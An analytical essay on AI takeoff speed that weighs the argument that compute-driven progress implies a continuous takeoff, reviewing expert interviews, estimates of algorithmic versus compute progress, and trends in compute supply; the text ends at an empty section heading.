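# Compute-driven AI progress, continuous takeoff, and the objection that current methods cannot reason causally

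## The argument and the terms it uses

AI forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from modest effects on the world to extreme ones. They disagree about whether takeoff will begin with a sudden jump or continue gradually from earlier progress. One argument for a continuous takeoff is that recent AI systems improved mostly because their developers used more and more computation, and the supply of computation grows steadily, so very capable AI should arrive gradually. The main objection is that current methods lack some necessary ability that no amount of computation will give them. The usual example is causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if somebody acted on the world, as opposed to noticing which things tend to occur together. If the objection is right, forecasters can infer very little from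 the steady growth of computation about how very capable AI will arrive.

### Jumps and speed

In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classified takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. This classification leaves open whether capability at some date is far above what one would have predicted by extrapolating earlier progress.

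Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, used numbers to illustrate the difference between discontinuous and continuous takeoff in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. If AI improves by one unit a year, then by two, and then all at once by twenty or a hundred, the takeoff is discontinuous, because capability has jumped far above the earlier trend. The takeoff is continuous if the yearly gain instead goes one, two, three, five and keeps rising, because capability stays on the same curve, though the world may still get very strange.

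A continuous takeoff can be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson, who measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that can do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years, and about an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

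Much of the writing on the subject uses "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous one. Shah avoided the word "slow" because, as he told the podcast's host, a continuous takeoff need not take longer in calendar time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that a continuous takeoff would be faster on average than a discontinuous one.

### How to tell a jump from a steep climb

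Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued for continuity, proposed an economic test in 2018. In the wording that Kokotajlo reproduces, a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same goes for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, compared with 100% for a one-year doubling. The world economy currently takes about twenty years to double, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test would therefore include four years of growth at about five times today's rate before the first one-year doubling began.

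Kokotajlo checked the test against estimates of world output going back to prehistory, looking for any doubling that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier one. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other doubling probably fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the records are thin. The industrial revolution was not one of the two, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff.

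The test's weakness is that it measures AI's effect on the economy, which could stay small until late even while AI improves in small steps. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which the AI-driven part of the economy grows faster than the rest but stays small until AI is close to transformative, and then total output rises sharply. Christiano's test would count that as a fast takeoff, although the technology improved gradually.

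Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the continuous view, predicts in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that world output will stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. He also complains that one can always find some step in a process that was continuous on some level. For example, he notes that there was an almost critical nuclear pile in Chicago about an hour before the first critical one. This seems a fair warning, since "continuous" is meaningless until one specifies what is continuous. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, separates the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact grows. The argument from compute is primarily about improvement.

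AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that arrived at once, a measure that can be applied to any quantity with a history. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate from ten years and large from 100, and does not record jumps of less than ten years.

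The result of this measure depends on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier trend. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship made eleven moderate jumps if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential. The ten-year threshold is also high for a field that moves as quickly as AI. A quantity that doubles every year would have to increase about a thousandfold at once to reach it, so an advance worth three or four years of progress would not count, even though it would feel very sudden to anyone working in the field.

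### What hangs on it

People who care whether AI progress will be sudden mostly care because gradual progress would give warnings. AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah on 6 August 2019, and its *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) gives gradual development as his main reason for optimism. If capability grows step by step, he expects AI systems to cause failures short of human extinction before any causes extinction, and he expects developers to learn from those earlier failures. He pictured an AI twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. He would worry if an AI twice as capable as a human were around for a few months and then somebody suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he guessed the chance of doom would be 70% or more, though he hardly endorsed the number because he could not picture such a world.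 Overall, he guessed a chance of around 90% that things would go well.

Researchers can also try a safety technique on a weaker system before anything depends on it, and Shah put great weight on this in the podcast. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, regulation is also easier to write and enforce in time if existing trends continue up to transformative AI.

Buck Shlegeris, Shah's fellow guest and then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was less reassured. Some safety problems occur in an AI with a human's abilities but not in one with a dog's, so tests on the weaker system may be poor evidence about the stronger one. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, while Shah put it at 5%. Shlegeris thought this gap came more from their views on how well people would coordinate than from their views on takeoff.

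A warning also helps only if people respond to it well. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reports her impression that MIRI's researchers expect developers to patch the visible symptom and redeploy. Yudkowsky's example was Covid, a smooth and locally predictable process to which he thought governments responded at a leisurely pace. If a continuous takeoff lasts only a year or two, there may be many warnings but very little time to act on them. Continuity makes correction possible, but how likely it is also depends on the takeoff's speed and on institutions.

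### Compute, training and algorithms

"Compute" means computation, measured in arithmetic operations called floating-point operations (FLOP). A modern AI system is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Software gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of data.

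Training compute is the number of operations used to train a network. It grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a network ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times the compute. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished network, and a system that reasons at length before it answers uses a lot of it.

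Spending more is only one way to get a better system. Researchers also find better network designs and better training procedures, and the same level of performance then takes fewer operations than it used to. This fall in the compute needed for a fixed result is algorithmic progress. If a certain test score took 100 units of training compute one year and 25 the next, algorithms have become four times as efficient. A developer who doubles the physical compute in the same year can do what would have taken eight times the compute with the old methods. Forecasters call that product effective compute:

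effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

The compute-centric slides treat an AI's capability as a function of the effective compute used to train it. On that view, a jump in capability could come only from a jump in physical compute, a jump in algorithmic efficiency, or a point on the curve where capability jumps even though effective compute does not. The argument for continuity has to rule out all three.

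### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Recent gains in AI came mostly from more compute.
2. The supply of compute does not jump.
3. Capability does not jump when compute does not.
4. Compute will still be the main driver of progress when AI becomes very capable.

Therefore takeoff will be continuous.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 supports premise 4, which would otherwise be a bare assertion. Nobody can observe what will drive AI progress at a future date, so the best available evidence is what has driven it recently.

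The conclusion also depends on each of the other premises. Compute could jump if, for instance, funding collapsed for some years while chips kept improving, and then came back. The field would then have a hardware overhang, which is enough existing compute to resume work at a large scale immediately. Premise 3 would fail if compute grew smoothly but some ability stayed absent over a long stretch of that growth and then appeared almost at once. Premise 4 would fail if something else replaced compute as the source of progress before AI became very capable. For example, AI systems might begin to improve AI software by themselves, quickly and on a fixed stock of chips, or a new idea might achieve what scale could not.

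The term "main driver" is loose, because compute could supply most of the progress over a decade while the rest arrived all at once. Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises by ten units in ten years, with eight coming from steadily growing compute and two from a single idea that arrives overnight. Compute adds 0.8 units a year, so the idea is worth two and a half years of earlier progress, which is a jump, but well below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. If the shares are reversed, compute adds 0.2 units a year and the idea is worth forty years. The argument therefore allows for some sudden algorithmic progress, provided that compute's share stays large during the years when takeoff happens.

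The objection from causal reasoning is to premise 4. Someone who makes it can grant that compute produced the recent gains, that its supply is steady, and that the abilities it buys come smoothly, but still claim that those abilities fall short of what very capable AI needs. Current systems learn largely from records of what has happened. On this view, no quantity of such records, however much compute is used to process them, can teach a system what would happen if someone took an action nobody has taken. Very capable AI would then depend on a missing idea, and trends in compute spending can't be used to predict when an idea will come or how suddenly. This would defeat the argument, but its conclusion could still be true, because takeoff might be continuous for some other reason.

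### Gleave, Shah and Shlegeris

Adam Gleave, like Shah a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a version of the argument on 27 August 2019, which AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) transcribes. He said the case for a jump mostly relies on a sudden insight, whereas AI seemed to him to progress through an accumulation of "bags of tricks" and a lot of compute. He did not expect a windfall of compute either, because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it and designing their own chips, but he allowed that a revival after a slump in funding might produce an overhang. He thought the strongest case for a discontinuity was the sudden improvement that researchers sometimes see while a system trains, but that somebody would already have trained other systems almost as good.

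None of this made him expect a leisurely takeoff. He found very fast exponential growth plausible, including a world in which output doubles in six months before it has ever doubled in twenty-four. (He was recalling Christiano's test from memory and said he was probably mangling it.)

Gleave's view only partly supports the argument, because he doubted premise 4. He gave only a 10 to 20% chance that small variants of 2019 techniques would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about all the intellectual work people can do. He described that possibility as almost the same as the claim that more compute is all one needs. He gave about a 50% chance that AGI would come from something radically different. He thought a good deal of research was needed on memory, the transfer of learning from one task to another, and the huge number of examples that systems required.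 He still thought a jump very unlikely, so his confidence must have rested less on compute than on the bags of tricks, that is, on the belief that ideas in AI also come in small pieces.

The host, Lucas Perry, gave the fullest statement of the compute argument in the podcast. He asked whether Shah believed that compute produces most advances in AI and will continue to, and that its growth is fairly predictable, whereas a discontinuity would take world-shattering insights into algorithms. Shah called this "a pretty good summary" and added a point unrelated to compute, that many people are trying hard to build AGI and it would be surprising if all of them had missed something really important. He had said earlier that the role of compute had become more and more obvious over the previous two years, though other things could also drive progress.

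Shlegeris drew a similar conclusion from the history of the field. Researchers had proposed convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, some twenty years before those networks did well on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. He thought the ideas behind recent advances were all either fairly obvious or decades old. In his view, capabilities were rising because people applied unremarkable ideas to more compute and data, and he would be "kind of surprised" if this did not continue all the way to transformative AI. Anyone predicting a jump has to posit another route to AI that gets there first. He considered that possible because more gifted young people were entering AI than ever, and because physics, unlike machine learning, has sometimes advanced through ideas that nobody had for fifty years.

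Shlegeris put the probability of a gradual takeoff at about 70% and warned that another hour's thought might change his mind. Shah put it at 95% if AGI comes within a couple of decades, perhaps 80% if it takes three to five, and 65 to 70% if it takes centuries, though when Shlegeris questioned the last figure, Shah agreed that 80% might be right there too. Shah explained that his estimates declined because a jump requires a change of paradigm, which becomes more likely over time. He was therefore less confident in premise 4 if AGI takes longer to arrive.

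Shah argued that takeoff could still be continuous even with a new paradigm. People quickly make the easy improvements to a new approach, and progress then becomes steady again, so takeoff would be sudden only if the approach brought AI to human level more or less at once. Shlegeris thought such a jump was plausible, though he agreed that this was "an insane sounding claim".

These conversations are a poor sample of expert opinion. Bergal reports that all five researchers her group interviewed, including Gleave, Shah and Christiano, seemed to expect no discontinuity, but the group had sought out people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. The conversations are still useful for the reasoning they contain. It starts from the claim, which can be checked against data, that recent AI progress came more from compute than from ideas.

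## How much of recent progress came from compute

Testing the premise that recent AI gains came mostly from more compute requires separating the effect of added compute from the effect of better methods. Researchers have done this mainly for language models, which learn to predict text, because performance records for hundreds of them go back more than a decade.

### How researchers divide the credit

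The usual starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers estimate the formula's constants from the results of many training runs. A common version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third.

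Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to this formula. They assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters than it has, and make a body of text behave as if it were longer, with both effects growing exponentially:

effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication year, Y₀ is a base year, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so g + h is the rate at which better methods alone increase effective compute.

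*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 4.1× a year for growth in the physical compute used to train notable models. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, or 1.5 times a year, algorithms become about 2.83 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.1 × 2.83, or about 11.6, each year.

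Gains from compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so one can divide the credit by counting doublings (base-2 logarithms). Compute growth of 4.1× a year is 2.04 doublings, and algorithmic efficiency growth of 2.8× is 1.5. Compute's share is 2.04 out of 3.54, or about 58%. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows by 6× a year, or 2.58 doublings, compute's share falls to about 44%. If "mostly" means more than half, the premise is true as long as algorithmic efficiency grew by less than 4.1× a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance took more than about six months to halve.

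### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It did not try to estimate how much of AI's progress came from compute. Ho and colleagues did, using a later estimate that compute doubled about every six months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" starts from results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had all the information needed for the analysis. The paper compares around 90 versions of its formula for predicting loss, testing each on data left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8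 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate makes algorithmic progress worth about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million times in the same period. That is some 14 doublings from algorithms and 20 from compute, which gives compute 58% of the total. (The paper describes it as slightly under two-thirds.)

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. In their formula, the effect of a better method depends on how large the model already is, so each factor's share changes with the order in which one adds the improvements. Shapley values average each factor's contribution over the possible orders. By this measure, larger models and more data together accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40%. Scale accounted for about 59% of the progress between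 a 2012 network and one from 2016, but about 93% between a 2018 model and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. The researchers think compute's share rose because spending on it accelerated, since they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

This is the best direct support for the premise, but it should be treated with caution. Nobody has observed an efficiency gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, between any two models in the data. Developers usually introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, later called that assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, the research institute where he works. He cites a calculation by Parker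 Whitfill that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected for, and he calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Slower progress in methods would mean that compute contributed a larger share.

### Faster estimates since 2025

Loss on old text collections is an odd measure of what people want from AI. Tests of useful abilities, known as benchmarks, are better in that respect, but successive models soon get nearly everything right on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, was one of the authors.) They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and fitted these numbers so that a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed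 that

C = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Llama models from Meta, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

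Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods contributed 0.30 of that, and compute growing at 4.1× a year should contribute 0.168 × log(4.1), or 0.24. As a rough check, the two add up to 0.54, close to the observed total, and compute's share is again about 44%.

The rate is very uncertain, though, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama families give rates of about 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because extra compute appears to improve capability less in that family, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1× to 50× a year.

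MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (24 December 2025) gives a still faster estimate. The author took a series of capability levels and measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. According to the full version of the post, the rates for individual levels ran from about 2× to nearly 30,000×. A commenter suspected that two models known for poor efficiency were driving the result, but without them the median was still 16× and the weighted average 44×. Given how erratic the method is, the author's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200×.

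Even if the MIRI figure is right, it measures how quickly others can repeat what somebody has already done. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. In one early case that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability for 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller one looks extraordinarily efficient. The speed of copying affects how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but takeoff depends on how quickly the most capable systems improve, and their developers have no stronger model to copy.

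Ho's 2026 review estimates software progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50×. This includes gains from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, its initial training on text. Ho calls the estimate a guess that could easily change. The table shows compute's implied share of progress under each estimate, assuming physical compute grows 4.1× a year.

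| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× (1.8–6.3×) | 58% (43–71%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 44% (27–100%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | 38% (27–67%) |
| MIRI, 2025, catch-up only | 16–60× | 26–34% |

Not all recent estimates are high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month figure with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× based on openly released models. Amodei's number would give compute almost exactly half. On this evidence, compute's share could easily be a third or two-thirds, so I would not want to base an argument on the claim that progress came mostly from compute.

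### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the estimates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a new design that halves the compute needed for a small model would also halve it for a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with experiments and found that it failed for the most important methods.

They began by removing modern components from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate results implied that all the tested changes together would reduce compute by a factor of 21.7 relative to a pre-2017 design, but the combined reduction was only 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for the methods they could not test still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

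They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The newer one, the transformer, dates from 2017 and is the basis of nearly all current language models. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that loss fell with compute C roughly as

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

transformer: C^(−0.093)

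Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. To reach an easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder level it needed 29 times as much. At the scale of 2017 training runs, the extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold.

The other method that mattered more at large scale was a rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. A 2020 rule allocated most of any extra compute to larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

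Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical notable model of 2023 and estimate that efficiency has improved about 3,360-fold in total since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of that gain. At 10^16 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the 2023 scale, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

These figures show why nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of compute and better methods. Going from 10^16 FLOP to the 2023 scale takes about 20 doublings of physical compute. The methods of 2023 add 12 more doublings at that scale, for 32 in all, but they would have added only about four at 10^16 FLOP. The other eight or so required both the better methods and the larger scale, so no further data could settle which should get the credit. Compute's share of the total is about 63% if those eight are credited to algorithms and about 87% if they are credited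 to compute.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs at a time. The series appears to gain about 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at about two times. An analyst who uses LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when no new algorithms were invented.

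The exact figures are much less certain than the pattern. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures rely on extrapolating across roughly five powers of ten in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction changes the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, and one method of calculation gives a range of 17 to over two million. The two large innovations account for most of the gain in every case. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might also narrow the gap.

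Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that the share from scale-dependent methods may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but later studies found gains of 7 and 20 times that grow with scale. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, the article also estimates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

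This both helps and hurts the argument from compute. It helps because much of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms would not have appeared without larger training runs, and because it suggests that growing compute makes good ideas easier to find. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer, which would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin in 2026 because even a poor version might be 100 times as efficient at today's scale. If nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, somebody would probably have stumbled on it before long.

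This counts against continuous takeoff because it suggests that progress in methods is uneven. Gleave had described AI as advancing through an accumulation of tricks, but by this account one idea produced 72% of the measured gain in efficiency and most of the tricks produced very little. Such an idea could in principle cause a jump. The transformer's 77-fold advantage at 2017 scale is a little over six doublings, or about two years of growth in effective compute at the rate in the worked example and three years of growth in physical compute alone. Both are well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and the rest of the benefit arrived gradually as training runs grew.

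### Better data

Studies that attribute all progress not explained by compute to "algorithms" also count improvements in data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the term misleading. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, generate additional data with other models, and buy more from specialist companies. Ho finds the argument plausible, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, do not look different enough in design to explain the million-fold efficiency gain that improvement of 10× a year would imply.

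For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth only a 3.7-fold increase. Switching both was worth about a 15-fold increase over the six years, much less than the 44-fold increase expected from multiplying the separate gains. That is 1.57× a year, and at that rate compute would account for about 76% of the growth in effective compute.

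Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Large training runs tend to break down because the numbers inside the network explode or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory. Much design research went into preventing this, and its main benefit was to make larger amounts of compute usable. An experiment with small models cannot detect that benefit. It may also exaggerate the value of careful filtering, because small models have much less capacity to waste on poor text than large ones do. Their results are also based on easy, mostly multiple-choice tests in English.

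Data complicates the premise because its supply is separate from that of compute. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selected from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. If better data produced much of the past gain, steady growth in compute does not guarantee further gains.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, each new GPT model from OpenAI used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* finds that it performed about as well as expected from the earlier trend, or slightly better. But Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

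GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of training compute to stay on the old trend, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5 did. It still scores higher on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, at 2.65 in its strongest setting compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The difference is about a year's progress at the usual rate. If the premise that compute drives progress refers only to the size of the final training run, GPT-5 is a clear exception.

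Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Developers had found that this could teach models to reason at length before answering, and improved results far more cheaply than scaling up pretraining again. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to need more training compute again once it had learned how to scale up the new method.

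The gains from reasoning models are hard to divide between compute and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved performance as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is slightly less than a year of growth in effective compute in the worked example. A study that counts only training compute would classify all of this as an algorithmic gain. But reasoning models get better answers by using much more inference compute, so some of the gain comes from that compute. Reinforcement learning may also work only above a certain scale, since training has nothing to reinforce if a model almost never succeeds. Forethought considers this likely but found no conclusive evidence. Laboratories publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend.

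### The compute behind better methods

The final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or serving users. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

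Experiments need to be large as well as numerous. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many new methods look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory can find out whether a method works at large scale only by running the larger test. Some of the progress that the studies credit to algorithms therefore also depended on the compute used to find those algorithms, though nobody has measured how much.

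The evidence therefore supports a broader and weaker premise than the original. Compute of some kind was necessary for most recent progress, including much of the progress in methods, but growth in training runs may have directly produced less than half of it. This difference matters to the argument for continuity because, if compute is necessary but not sufficient, a hardware overhang could build up while researchers lack an idea they need.

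## Whether the supply of compute can jump

Supply can jump only if someone finds a large stock of unused or underused compute. Heavy spending leaves less compute unused, which is why Gleave told AI Impacts in 2019 that he did not expect such a find. Spending has grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

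### The usual rate of growth

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The annual rate is a little higher than the 4.1× that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in general.

Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training has risen 3.5× a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.2× a year, close to the observed rate.

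Evidence on the newest models is limited because their developers rarely disclose training compute. In July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though xAI had released the model a year earlier. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's disclosure of how much electrical power its data centres draw. From this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, reaching the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold a year, so OpenAI at least had enough chips to stay near the trend.

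Data centres have also grown in fairly small steps. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose on eight occasions between then and May 2026, and never more than doubled in one step. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so outsiders can usually see a large addition coming. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. This is about two and a half times the present record, but less than the roughly five million that the seven-month trend implies for that date.

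Sales of AI chips have accelerated suddenly once. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At the later rate, sixfold growth would have taken two years, so the surge brought supply forward by about a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Shipments from individual suppliers are more erratic. For example, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

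When demand for compute jumps, the supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it sought more compute to match. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from the first quarter to the second. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30% this year, as one would expect when buyers compete for a supply that can't expand quickly.

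### A 10,000-fold larger run

A sensible developer with a promising new design would train at least one intermediate system before giving the design 10,000 times the usual compute. A run 100 times larger than usual would cost only 1% as much as the full run, would show whether the design worked at scale, and might also reveal dangerous behaviour. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff imagine a laboratory making the full leap in one step, but nobody has ever made a leap of that size.

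At fivefold growth a year, the number of years of trend in a 10,000-fold jump is

ln(10,000) / ln(5) ≈ 5.7

The imaginary laboratory's leap equals 5.1 years of growth if compute grows sixfold a year and 6.6 years if it grows fourfold. Both are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it at fivefold annual growth, compute would have to jump by a factor of 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

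This calculation measures a jump in compute, but people worry about jumps in capability. A 10,000-fold increase in compute would add roughly 1.55 units of capability, or 2.8 years of progress at the recent rate, according to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. This is less than 5.7 years because a normal year's progress also includes better methods, and this jump does not. The estimate assumes that capability keeps rising smoothly with the logarithm of compute. If an important ability appeared abruptly, even a modest jump in compute could matter much more.

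The world does not have enough compute for such a run. A run 10,000 times larger than Grok 4's would need 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, about 40% of its theoretical peak, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^29 operations a year, and the run would occupy all of them for 25 years.

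### Concentrating compute in one run

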